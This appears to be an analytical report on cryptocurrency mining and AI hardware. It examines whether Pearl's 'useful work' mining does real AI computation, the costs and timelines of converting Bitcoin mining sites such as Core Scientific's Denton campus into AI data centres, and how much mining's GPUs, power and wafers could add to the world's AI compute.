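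Pearl's miners multiply tables of whole numbers from −64 to 64. Basu found that the checking software tests whether the numbers are in this range, whether a recomputed tile matches the miner's, and whether the final hash meets the target. It doesn't test whether the numbers come from an AI model. Pearl's reference miner fills the tables with random numbers.

Basu then wrote a miner that did the same. In a first test at very low difficulty, all 20 of its proofs passed. Later versions submitted 44 proofs to a mining pool, which accepted them all. Three came from an Nvidia RTX 3090. The other 41 came from an AMD data-centre GPU, although press reports had described Pearl as limited to Nvidia hardware.

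To find out what other miners do, Basu searched the program he calls the dominant mining software for readable text. He found 4,803 pieces of text related to mining and none related to common AI software. When he ran the program, it earned coins while using only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little for the weights of a typical language model.

This is good evidence about one program, but Basu concludes that the whole network "produces zero useful AI computation". He looked at 8,012 machines belonging to the 15 largest miners in a pool with about 21% of the network's hash rate. He didn't examine Pearl's official pool, which accepts only H100 and H200 cards. His claim probably holds for most of the network, but he hasn't shown that it holds for all of it.

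The estimates of the network's size are also rougher than they look in headlines such as that of Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*. Nobody counted 320,000 cards. Pearl had a hash rate of 24 EH/s, and

24 EH/s ÷ 75 TH/s per RTX 3090 = 320,000.

Basu's classification puts RTX 3090s at 75 to 120 TH/s, so the number of cards could be as low as 200,000. The 112 megawatts is 350 watts for each of the 320,000 cards. The real network had a mix of cards, and a quarter of the machines were in the class of the RTX 3060 and 3070.

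For comparison with other AI hardware, H100s are more useful. Basu gives 500 to 700 TH/s for an H100, so the network equalled roughly 40,000 of them about five weeks after its launch. (Pearl's hash rate isn't comparable with Bitcoin's, since an H100 can't reach even 1 TH/s at Bitcoin's puzzle.)

### The effect on GPU rental

Basu found that prices for budget cards on Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, rose by 38% on average and that the share of cards in use rose from 57% to 94%. The clearest change came after the mining software's public release on 15 May. The RTX 3090 had cost about $0.15 an hour for six months, but its median price rose from $0.145 to $0.276 within two weeks.

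Given the timing, Pearl probably caused much of this rise. But Basu dates Pearl's launch to about March and credits Pearl with an earlier rise in use, from 57% to 77%. If the network started on 27 April, as Philpot reports, some of that earlier rise probably happened before mining was possible.

Basu tries to separate Pearl's effect from the general demand for AI by comparing budget cards with data-centre GPUs, whose prices rose by 15%. Budget card prices rose by 23 percentage points more, and this difference is his estimate of Pearl's effect. The estimate could be too low, because people also mined Pearl on data-centre GPUs, or too high, if demand for budget cards was growing faster for other reasons. He converts it into a cost of $600,000 a year, which assumes that prices stay high for a whole year. He calls this cost a deadweight loss, but most of it is a transfer from people who rent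 GPUs to people who own them.

Vast.ai also shows only a small part of the network. Basu estimates that mining took up about 740 machines there. Even with four cards in each machine, that would be less than 1% of 320,000 cards.

Pearl shows how quickly GPUs can move between mining and AI, but in this case they moved to mining. Basu cites a video in which a miner describes moving five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl, believing the cards were still doing useful work for AI.

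### Permission and practice

Pearl's protocol permits useful work by design, but this doesn't mean that its miners do useful work. People who argue about Pearl often confuse the two claims. Komargodski and colleagues acknowledge that miners choose their own tables, and they consider work useful if someone will pay for the result. Philpot thinks the mechanism is sound but agrees with Basu that nobody was buying the results of most of the mining.

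Pearl doesn't seem to have published a reply to Basu. Its white paper describes a future market in which customers could submit work, and Pearl's best example of a real buyer is Together AI's discounted model. Philpot writes that the mining proofs come from the answers to customers' questions, but Basu writes that Together AI answers the questions separately from the mining network and uses revenue from the coins only to lower the price. Neither gives measurements to support his account. If Philpot is right, a small part of the network does what Pearl promises.

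Miners should be able to earn more by doing useful work while they mine. Basu guesses that running real inference would reduce a miner's hash rate by 10–30%. By his figures, an RTX 4090 earned about $0.67 an hour from mining at a price of $0.76 per coin, so the reduction would cost $0.07 to $0.20 an hour. Renting the card cost $0.55 an hour, so a miner who could sell inference for even half that price would gain by doing both. A lack of customers and suitable software is a more likely obstacle than the lost mining income.

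Many of the machines also lack memory. Basu stresses that every machine he analysed could run a standard inference program, but this doesn't mean it could run a model that people would pay for. Together AI's model takes up 31 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. About 90% of the machines were in classes below the RTX 5090, and most cards in those classes have 24 gigabytes or less. Because mining needs so little memory, Pearl attracts cards that are hard to use for large models.

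A stricter check wouldn't easily solve the problem. Basu shows that random tables look different from real weights, because the random numbers are spread evenly while most weights are close to zero. But a miner can draw random numbers that follow nearly the same pattern as real weights, with almost no extra computation. Checkers would need to know where the tables came from, for example through a customer's signature. Even then, miners could pose as their own customers unless doing so cost them more than it earned.

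### Does useful work make attacks cheaper?

A proof-of-work ledger is secure because rewriting its history is expensive. An attacker has to produce blocks faster than everyone else combined, and in Bitcoin the electricity used for this produces nothing else of value. If the results are useful for something else, the attacker can sell them and recover part of the cost. An AI company might even attack with computations it was going to do anyway.

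The reply is that honest miners can sell their results too. Suppose a unit of work costs c and its result sells for v. Miners keep joining until their total net cost, W × (c − v), equals the reward R, where W is the number of units of work. An attacker who wants to match them must do the same amount of work, so the attacker's net cost is also R. It is the same in ordinary proof of work, where v is zero. Useful work lowers the net cost of each unit, but miners then do more units, all of which the attacker has to match.

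This reply works only if most honest miners have customers. If they multiply random numbers, as most of Pearl's miners seem to, then W is R/c, while an attacker with customers pays R × (1 − v/c). By Basu's estimate, Pearl paid its miners about $1.6 million a day, or $68,000 an hour. An attacker who could recover 80% of the cost would spend a net $14,000 or so an hour to match them.

The hardware makes this worse because GPUs can go back to AI work after an attack, while the ASICs needed to attack Bitcoin lose most of their value if the attack destroys confidence in the coin. The leading AI systems, with more than 100,000 chips each, are also larger than Pearl's whole network was at the end of May.

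Pearl would be much harder to attack if AI companies mined honestly with their ordinary work. They would do so as long as the coins were worth more than the overhead. At Basu's rental price of $1.50 an hour, an H100 costs $36 a day. With a 2% overhead, mining would cost $0.72 a day per chip, so the same $1.6 million could attract up to about 2.3 million H100s. With Basu's overhead of 10–30%, the limit would be 150,000 to 450,000. At these limits, each chip would earn only enough to cover its overhead, so AI companies would save almost nothing on training or inference.

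## How quickly can a Bitcoin mining site become an AI data centre?

A Bitcoin miner can also make money from AI without any change to the mining puzzle, by rebuilding its site as a data centre for someone else's AI chips. In the best-documented example, at Denton in Texas, the mining company Core Scientific had the first 8 megawatts (MW) running seven months after construction began. It reached 262 MW 20 months after construction began, and 25 months after its first large AI contract. Such a conversion takes longer than loading new software onto a graphics card, but probably less time than waiting for a new grid connection.

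### What stays and what has to go

The tenant mainly wants the grid connection. It comes with a substation, which lowers the voltage from the transmission lines, and land where a large electrical load already operates. Some of the staff and permits can stay too. In PC Gamer's *Ever-opportunistic bitcoin miners in the US*, which draws on a Wired report, the investor Meltem Demirors describes the usual deal, in which the miner supplies "the powered shell" and removes the mining machines, and the tenant brings the GPUs.

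Much of the shell often has to go as well. Most mining halls are cooled by air, while the newest AI chips usually need liquid cooling. According to insights4vc (2026), in *Bitcoin Mining's AI Pivot*, an investors' newsletter, miners are gutting their halls to put in the plumbing. At Denton, contractors were still trying to pour concrete more than half a year after work began. Core Scientific even had to correct its accounts because it had wrongly recorded the value of assets it was going to remove, as Butterfill (2026), in *CoinShares 2026 Report*, explains. (CoinShares is an investment firm that specialises in cryptocurrency.)

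Butterfill notes that most of the AI contracts miners have signed, worth over $70 billion in total, are for new data centres rather than converted mining buildings. The new data centres may still displace mining if they use power that now goes to it.

A converted site also has less power for computers than it had for mining. In June 2024, Core Scientific agreed to convert 100 MW of mining infrastructure to supply about 70 MW to GPUs owned by CoreWeave, the former Ethereum miner. The other 30 MW presumably goes mostly to cooling and backup capacity.

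Location rules out more sites, because AI customers want fast fibre and often a major city nearby. Core Scientific (2024) had contracts for 1,200 MW of power and considered about 700 MW of it suitable for AI on these grounds. After the usual losses, that would leave 500 MW for computers, or 42% of the contracted power.

This estimate may have been too cautious. By mid-2026, Core Scientific had leased about 1.1 gigawatts, including 530 MW at five sites to the chip maker AMD. But the company had also been adding power, including about 300 MW at Dalton in Georgia and Pecos in Texas, so the higher total doesn't show that the sites it once ruled out were suitable.

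### Power that can be switched off

Miners lose only the guesses they would have made while switched off, so many agree to shut down when the grid is short of electricity, in return for payments or cheaper power. In June 2024, Core Scientific stopped parts of its fleet several times and delivered 23,366 megawatt-hours to its grid partners, or an average of 32 megawatts over the month. IREN earned $1.8 million from such arrangements in the last quarter of 2025, according to Butterfill.

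An outage does much more harm at an AI data centre than at a mining site. A training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, customers can't use the models hosted there, and expensive chips sit idle. Most AI hosting contracts therefore require nearly continuous power, so a converted site needs batteries and backup generators that a mining site can do without.

The site's grid connection may also need to change. Wu points out that many miners got their connections as interruptible loads, while AI data centres need firm power. Switching to firm power means renegotiating the agreement with the grid operator and may require a new study of the effects on the grid. If the operator approved a 100 MW site on the understanding that it would switch off at peak times, the site can't necessarily draw 100 MW around the clock.

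Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI* proposes that a site run AI models for users by day and mine at night, arguing that people use the models mainly during business hours. In its simulation, with electricity at $40 per MWh, running models earned the most after costs, mining came second and training models lost money.

Mining could be a sensible way to use power that would otherwise go to waste. But Schwab's plan requires buying two sets of machines, and AI chips are so expensive that their owners have a strong reason to find night-time work for them, such as training or jobs that can wait. Core Scientific, for one, is giving up mining.

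### What a megawatt costs

Butterfill estimates that mining infrastructure costs about $0.7–1 million per MW and AI infrastructure $8–15 million. IREN's figure of about $11 million per EH/s for power and buildings supports the mining estimate. IREN's fleet uses 15 joules per trillion attempts, so one EH/s takes 15 MW, which works out to about $0.73 million per MW.

Reusing a mining site can save only a little money. Even if an AI data centre could use everything on a site that cost $1 million per MW, it would save at most an eighth of the lowest cost figure for an AI data centre. The main reason to buy a mining site must therefore be to save time.

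The published costs for Denton are hard to compare because they cover different things. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) puts the conversion at $635 million, a developer's estimate from a filing about disabled access made just after work began. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific plans to invest about $6.1 billion. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) gives $9.9 billion, which apparently includes the chips.

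Dividing these by 262 MW gives $2.4 million, $23 million and $38 million per MW. Only the first is below CoinShares' range, and it probably leaves out much of the electrical and cooling equipment. The second is above the range and may include some of the tenant's equipment. The best single figure for construction without chips is the $11–12 million per MW that Core Scientific expects to spend on its newer AMD sites, as reported in MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

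CoreWeave, the tenant, paid for most of the work at first. Under the June 2024 contract, it agreed to fund all the changes and recover about $300 million through lower hosting fees. In the third quarter of 2025, it funded $196.4 million of Core Scientific's $244.5 million in capital expenditures (Core Scientific, 2025). A year later, Core Scientific's quarterly capital expenditures had risen to $985 million. By then the company had $4.3 billion of long-term debt, according to *Core Scientific Aktie* (2026), a German report on its shares, and it was looking for loans to build the AMD sites. A miner needs a rich tenant or willing lenders to convert a large site, even if the site has a good grid connection.

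### What a megawatt earns

Press reports often give AI revenue per megawatt without saying over what period. IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft, for example, is worth $9.7 billion for 200 MW. That is $48.5 million per MW over the full term, or $9.7 million per MW per year. Core Scientific's twelve-year contracts with CoreWeave are worth $10.2 billion for 590 MW, which is $17.3 million per MW over the full term, or $1.4 million per MW per year.

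A better unit is revenue per MWh, the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. IREN's contract brings in about $1,100 per MWh and Core Scientific's about $165. Most of the remaining difference is due to the chips. IREN rents out its own GPUs, which is called selling AI cloud services, while Core Scientific rents out powered and cooled space for someone else's computers, which is called colocation.

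TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) compares colocation and cloud revenue from the second quarter of 2026 with what mining machines earned around the start of September:

| Use of the power | Revenue per MWh |
|---|---|
| Mining with an Antminer S21 Pro | $113 |
| Mining with an Antminer S23 Hyd, the latest model | $179 |
| AI colocation (median of six companies) | about $175–180 |
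| AI cloud (median of four companies) | $941 |

The colocation figures range from $86 to $300 and depend on guesses about when new capacity began to earn money, because a hall that opens halfway through a quarter brings in only half a quarter's rent. They still agree well with the usual rents, which landlords quote in dollars per kilowatt per month. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners are transforming into AI utilities based on math* converts a range of $120–180 into $139–208 per MWh, assuming that the site uses 1.2 MWh for every MWh that reaches the computers.

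Colocation brings in no more revenue per MWh than the newest mining machines. It may bring in less per megawatt of grid connection, because only about 70% of the power reaches the tenant's computers. TheEnergyMag found that a machine mining Zcash, a smaller coin, earned far more than either, at $586 per MWh. It had earned over $700 just over a week earlier.

A company that leases its site for AI has lower running costs than a miner, since the tenant often pays for the electricity. Core Scientific expects its 1.1 gigawatts of AI leases to bring in $1.8 billion a year and leave $1.6 billion after operating costs, or about $1.4 million per MW. A fleet of S21 Pro mining machines would leave about $0.55 million per MW after electricity at $50 per MWh, but before wages and repairs.

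But the miner invests far less. At the prices IREN assumed in late 2024, machines and infrastructure cost about $2 million per MW, so the S21 Pro fleet would earn back its cost in under four years, compared with about eight years for the AMD sites. This assumes mining income stays the same, which it rarely does. In early 2026, income was down to about $30 a day per petahash per second (10^15 attempts per second). At that level, a machine as efficient as IREN's earns $83 per MWh, and the payback time doubles to about seven years.

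AI therefore appeals to miners who have limited grid power and can borrow a lot of money. A 12- or 15-year contract with a solvent tenant makes borrowing much easier, and mining offers no comparable contract. AI cloud services bring in more revenue but carry more risk. Of the four companies, Bitdeer had the highest revenue per MWh, at about $1,213, but its AI cloud business cost more to run than it earned.

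### Core Scientific's 590 megawatts

Core Scientific had an unusually good start because it had already worked with CoreWeave, hosting thousands of its GPUs from 2019 to 2022. In March 2024 the two companies signed a contract for 16 MW in Austin. Core Scientific delivered the capacity more than a month early, but the site was already a data centre.

The larger deals followed within months:

- On 3 June 2024, CoreWeave contracted for 200 MW at several mining sites. Work was to begin early in the second half of 2024, and the sites were to be running in the first half of 2025.
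- Later that June, it added the 70 MW mentioned above.
- In August, Core Scientific announced another 112 MW, due in the first half of 2026.
- The last option that year was for 120 MW, with work starting in the second half of 2025 and operation a year later, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave to secure 120MW from Core Scientific for GPU cloud*.

With Austin, these add up to 518 MW, and a later expansion at Denton raised the total to about 590 MW. The most useful measure of progress is billed capacity, which is the capacity the tenant has started paying for.

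| Date | Capacity billed | Months since 3 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 120 MW | 19 |
| March 2026 | about 200 MW | 21 |
| End of June 2026 | 395 MW | 25 |
| End of September 2026 | 485 MW | 28 |
| Early 2027 (planned) | about 590 MW | about 32 |

Core Scientific had promised the first stage, 200 MW, by the middle of 2025, but its total billed capacity didn't reach that level until about nine months later. Its forecasts were still too optimistic close to the deadline. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) gives a target of 250 MW for the end of 2025, more than twice what the company had achieved by then.

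The company then caught up, billing for 395 MW against the 398 MW that its deals from March to August 2024 had scheduled for mid-2026. It added about 40 MW a month in the first nine months of 2026. Extrapolating from the first 18 months would have greatly underestimated growth in the next nine, because several sites were nearing completion at the same time.

Announcements can also overstate progress by reporting energised capacity, which has power but may not have a paying customer yet. In March 2026, Core Scientific had energised about 350 MW, while Butterfill put its billed capacity at about 200 MW. Billed capacity passed 350 MW by the end of June, so the last stage, installing and testing the equipment, seems to take up to four months.

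Core Scientific (2026) reported the 485 MW in November, with annualised revenue of over $700 million. That is about $165 per MWh, the same rate implied by the June 2024 contract of $290 million a year for 200 MW. The project was delayed, but the rent was as planned. The remaining 105 MW, at Dalton, should be ready in early 2027.

In June 2024, the company planned to keep mining at some sites and to move some machines there from the sites it was converting. By December 2025 it was aiming to end mining by 2028, and in November 2026 its finance chief, Jim Nygaard, said it would stop by the end of that year (Ng, 2026, *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges*). Mining then brought in only 7.5% of revenue.

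AI wasn't the only cause. When the company wrote down its mining assets by $266.5 million in early 2026, it blamed the price of bitcoin, low mining income and falling prices for used machines. Those falling prices also suggest that buyers aren't eager to take all the ASICs from converted sites and run them elsewhere.

### Inside the Denton conversion

Core Scientific finished adding 72 MW of infrastructure at Denton in June 2024, the month of its first large contract with CoreWeave. Five months later, it began converting the campus. Epoch AI has reconstructed the stages from satellite images, company statements and public records:

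| Date | Stage | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Construction begins | 0 |
| End of May 2025 | First 8 MW running | 7 |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW billed, half the campus energised | 14 |
| Start of March 2026 | 131 MW running | 16 |
| Start of July 2026 | 262 MW running | 20 |
| End of May 2027 (projected) | 282 MW running | 31 |

The state filing gave a completion date of 29 December 2025, or 14 months of work. By then, about a quarter of the 262 MW was earning money. Heavy rain and wind in the summer of 2025 caused some of the delay. Builders lost about 60 days, and completion slipped by several months, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). CoreWeave's internal messages also mentioned setbacks caused by its partners.

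After a year of construction, CoreWeave installed the chips in a few weeks. Only a few racks had arrived in November 2025, but by the end of December it had installed more than 16,000 GPUs, including over 2,000 in a single day.

Epoch AI estimates that the campus now holds the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. It seems to infer the number of chips largely from the site's power, so its figures may exceed what is installed. Its estimate for the end of December, 65,000 H100-equivalents, would require nearly 30,000 of the B200 chips it thinks the site uses, well above the 16,000 reported. This possible overestimate matters less once a building is full. The current estimate for this one former mining site, filled with new chips, is more than half of what all of Ethereum's mining cards might have added up to.

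### How IREN emptied its halls

IREN buys its own GPUs and rents out their computing power, so it pays for the chips as well as the buildings. It signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners' real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* describes the plan as 200 MW of computers at the 750 MW Childress campus in Texas, with the GPUs arriving during 2026. That allows at most about 14 months from contract to full deployment, on a site that already had power.

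IREN took its mining machines out of use much faster. Its hash rate fell from 45.3 to 8.8 EH/s in one quarter of 2026. At 15 joules per trillion attempts, the machines behind the lost 36.5 EH/s had used about 550 MW.

AI wasn't yet using all of the 550 MW by the end of the summer. IREN's cloud revenue was $17.3 million in the last quarter of 2025, when the company had about 10,900 GPUs. By early September 2026, TheEnergyMag was reporting annualised cloud revenue of $1 billion, roughly 14 times the earlier rate. At the magazine's estimate of $807 in revenue per MWh for IREN, this would take about 140 MW of computers. Cooling would add to that, and the dates don't match exactly, but most of the 550 MW probably still lacked buildings or chips. A miner can switch off its ASICs in a day, so a drop in its hash rate is weak evidence of how much AI capacity it has running.

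### The count of 2,700 megawatts

Wu, at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found from annual filings that 11 listed miners had committed about 2,700 MW of operational power capacity to AI by the end of 2025. The count excludes capacity that miners had contracted for AI but not yet energised, which would roughly double AI's share. It also excludes private companies and most miners outside the United States, and Wu says that no public source tracks the total.

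Much of the "committed" 2,700 MW must have been power at live sites that the owners had set aside for AI but were not yet using for it. Some of it may still have been used to mine bitcoin. Core Scientific was billing for only 120 MW at the time. According to Butterfill's report, published three months later, TeraWulf had 39 MW of AI capacity online and Cipher had no AI revenue yet. Hut 8 expected to open its first hall at River Bend in Louisiana in early 2027. IREN's 10,900 GPUs would have needed a few tens of megawatts at most. Together, these five companies probably had around 200 MW of AI computers running.

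The figure is best used as an estimate of what could be converted within two or three years. It would be a serious mistake to multiply this figure by chips per megawatt and add the result to the AI hardware that existed at the end of 2025.

### Faster than a new connection?

Wu's figure of three to five years for a new grid connection comes from a study of power plants waiting to join the grid, so it is only a rough guide to how long data centres wait for supply. Waiting times also vary with the region and the size of the load.

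If the range is about right, a conversion like Denton's, which took 25 months from contract to 262 MW, saves roughly one to three years. This assumes the owner of an empty site can build while waiting for power. The saving is smaller if the old connection has to be upgraded or renegotiated, and it disappears once miners run out of suitable sites and have to apply for new power.

Existing mining sites may become more attractive if new sites meet more resistance. Ng cites a Reuters report that opponents of data-centre development were among the winners of the US midterm elections in November 2026. But neighbours who tolerated a mining operation may object to a larger building with generators, so a permit may still be hard to get.

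### Miners that keep mining

Some companies were still adding mining machines while others were removing them. In the first quarter of 2026, Bitdeer's hashrate grew from 43.2 to 50.3 EH/s and MARA's from 51.9 to 55.5 EH/s, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026). Both also had AI projects, so a company that expands its mining hasn't necessarily rejected AI. CleanSpark is a less certain example, because Butterfill lists it among the companies that still put mining first, but insights4vc quotes it as saying in the same quarter that investment in mining "doesn't make a lot of sense" at current prices.

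Owners of other sites keep mining because they have little choice. MARA runs containers of about 10 MW at the edge of the grid, and Butterfill describes similar operations that use surplus renewable power or gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off. This power is cheap because it is remote or unreliable. At Denton's density, 10 MW would support about 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a useful small data centre. But the owner would have to pay for fibre, batteries and generators, and the power would then no longer be cheap.

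Butterfill expects mining to move towards these places as AI takes the better ones. He also thinks some companies might return to mining if it became much more profitable. That is plausible for sites where construction hasn't started, but much less likely at a site like Denton, where the owner has a 12-year contract and the building cost many times as much as a mining hall.

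## How much could mining add to the supply of AI hardware?

The graphics cards that still mine would probably add well under 1% to the world's supply of AI computing power, and Bitcoin's ASICs would add nothing. Mining's largest possible contribution is electricity. Bitcoin uses enough to run 10 to 13 million H100-equivalents, a quarter to a third of the total sold by September 2026. But someone would still have to buy those chips, and chip makers are already short of the memory they need.

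### The world's stock of AI chips

In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. The two figures may be consistent, because the second includes roughly 4 million sold in the last three months of the year. Not all of the 20 million were running by then. If chips take three months to go into use after sale, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if they take six months, about 12 million were.

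The stock has grown a lot since then. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. A growth rate of 2.5 a year is about 26% a quarter, so sales of 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 would have become 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million in the next three. The total by the end of September 2026 is then

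20 + 5.0 + 6.3 + 7.9 ≈ 39 million H100-equivalents.

The growth of the total stock gives nearly the same answer. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the computing capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in a year. Nine months of growth at that rate would raise the stock from 20 million to 41 million. As a further check, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2 million H100-equivalents for the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. That is a quarter of the 7.9 million, which seems reasonable for the second-largest family of AI chips.

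So the stock was roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, and chip makers were adding nearly 90,000 a day. Both figures are extrapolated from rough data. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most of its estimates for individual chips is about twice the low end. The database counts chips when makers deliver them, doesn't subtract retired chips, and covers only the main makers of dedicated AI chips, so it leaves out gaming cards.

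Published totals go out of date within months. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a feature by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues from before the November 2026 midterm elections, says that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips "today". That number seems to be Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, which also counts H100-equivalents rather than chips. A forecaster who divided mining capacity by it would overstate mining's relative size by a factor of two.

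### Cards that still mine

Nobody seems to publish a count of all the graphics cards used in mining, so any estimate has to start from the parts that people have measured. In March 2023, the hardware behind at least 12% of Ethereum's old hash rate was still mining other coins. If all of Ethereum's mining hardware was equivalent to 430,000 to 800,000 H100s, that share was equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000. Pearl had the equivalent of roughly 40,000 H100s around the end of May 2026. Together these come to 90,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2–0.4% of the AI chip stock.

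This total is very rough. Its first part is more than three years old, and poor mining income has probably driven many of those cards out of mining since. Others will have moved to Pearl, so the total counts them twice. But the 12% was a minimum, and Pearl may have grown after May. Even twice the higher figure would be only 0.7% of the stock, or a little over three days of new AI chip sales.

Peak arithmetic speed also overstates what old cards can do. Li's article compares chips by how many requests they could serve at once for AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep a lot of text in memory. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that this index depends on memory size, memory speed and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much bigger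 lead than it has in arithmetic. The exact ratio is doubtful, because in a test with a real model the GB300 ran at only about half the speed the index predicted. Still, an 8-gigabyte mining card without fast links would clearly provide a smaller share of the world's capacity for this work than of its arithmetic speed.

### How much power does Bitcoin use?

Nobody meters the whole Bitcoin network, but its power is simply the hash rate times the energy per attempt. A rate of 941 EH/s is 941 million terahashes per second, and at the 15 joules per terahash of IREN's fleet that comes to

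941 million TH/s × 15 J/TH ≈ 14 GW.

At 20 joules per terahash, the network would draw about 19 GW. IREN's machines are fairly efficient, so the network's average is probably above 15 joules per terahash.

Mining income puts a rough ceiling on the network's power draw. In early 2026, miners earned about $30 a day per petahash per second. At that hash rate, a machine that needs 25 joules per terahash uses 0.6 MWh a day, which costs $30 at $50 per MWh. Less efficient machines would lose money at that price, giving their owners a good reason to switch them off. The network average should therefore be under 25 joules per terahash, and its total draw under about 24 GW, unless many miners have much cheaper electricity. These figures leave out cooling and electrical losses at the sites.

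Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as cited in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, puts the power of AI data centres at about 29.6 GW in late 2025. Chips accounted for 11.8 GW, and cooling, networking and other equipment for the rest. The total is almost exactly 2.5 times the chips' share, so it looks like a calculated capacity rather than a measurement of the power the data centres used.

Bitcoin therefore used about half to two-thirds as much power as AI did at the end of 2025. The ratio has fallen since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's power capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW in two years, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, so the power needed per H100-equivalent fell by roughly a quarter each year. If the same is true of the whole industry, 2.6 times as much computing would need about 1.95 times as much power, and AI data centres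 would reach nearly 60 GW by late 2026. Bitcoin's 14–19 GW would be a quarter to a third of that. After two more years of the same growth, which is a big assumption, it would be 6–9% of AI's power use.

### What could 2,700 megawatts run?

Much less power than this is actually moving to AI. The best count is the 2,700 MW that 11 listed miners had committed by the end of 2025, and how many chips it could run depends on the power each one needs. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI's chip sales documentation gives the total draw of a data centre as roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which makes 1.4 kW per H100:

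2,700 MW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.9 million H100s.

Other reasonable conversions give different answers.

| Basis for the conversion | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents from 2,700 MW |
|---|---|---|
| All AI data centres, late 2025 | 1.73 kW | 1.6 million |
| H100s at twice their rated power | 1.4 kW | 1.9 million |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.09 kW | 2.5 million |
| Denton, mid-2026 | 1.04 kW | 2.6 million |

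The row for all data centres is based on dividing the AI Index's 29.6 GW by its estimate of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Those data centres include older, less efficient chips, while miners' tenants mostly install new ones, so the true number may be nearer the bottom of the table. But some companies report only the power that reaches the computers. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW is such a figure, its row is too optimistic.

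The sites' 2,700 MW could hold 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 5% of the existing stock of 40 million, or three weeks of AI chip sales. The sites don't come with these chips. Filling them would cost about $80 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, or $100 billion at Denton's reported cost per megawatt. Where tenants have already moved in, their chips are already counted in the 40 million.

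The same arithmetic for the whole Bitcoin network gives the upper limit on what mining's power could do for AI:

| Part of mining | H100-equivalents | Share of 40 million | Time to sell as many new AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 0 | 0% | none |
| GPUs that still mine | 90,000–140,000 | 0.2–0.4% | 1–2 days |
| Power committed by end of 2025, with new chips | 1.6–2.6 million | 4–7% | 3–4 weeks |
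| All of Bitcoin's power, with new chips | 10–13 million | 25–34% | 4–5 months |

The scenario in the last row is a thought experiment. Carrying it out would cost $420–570 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt, and many sites are too small, too remote or too often switched off. Converting a large site also takes years, and by then AI companies would be buying far more than 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter if present trends continued.

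### If miners stopped ordering ASICs

Chip factories could in principle make AI chips instead of chips for new mining machines. They build both kinds on wafers, round slices of silicon that each hold many chips, and the most advanced mining chips need some of the same production lines as AI chips.

There seems to be no public figure for how many wafers miners use, but one can be estimated from Intel's Bonanza Mine. The 300 chips in a 3,600-watt machine contain about 4,250 square millimetres of silicon, or 1.2 square millimetres per watt. If the whole network had the same ratio, 14–19 GW of machines would contain 17 to 22 billion square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the entire fleet would need about 235,000 to 315,000 wafers, before allowing for defects and waste.

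This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because other makers' chips run at different voltages and draw more or less power per unit of area. If miners replace their machines every four years, they would need 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers with the 3- to 5-nanometre processes used for leading AI chips in the period that supplied AI chips for 2025. Miners' orders would be about 2% of that, and less if some of their chips use older processes.

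The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of those wafers, or 400,000. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. Giving the miners' 2% to the four designers would raise their supply by 15–20%. If wafers were all that AI chips needed, that would put production about two months ahead of its present growth path.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor closely enough for data to move between them at the required speed. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Mining ASICs need neither, so if miners stopped buying them, they would free only wafers, which were the easiest of the three inputs to get.

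Suppose there are enough wafers for 120 AI chips, enough packaging for 110 and enough memory for 100. Factories can finish only 100 chips, even if miners give up enough wafers for another 20. The spare wafer lines can't simply switch to memory, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI processors, doesn't make high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in their own factories.

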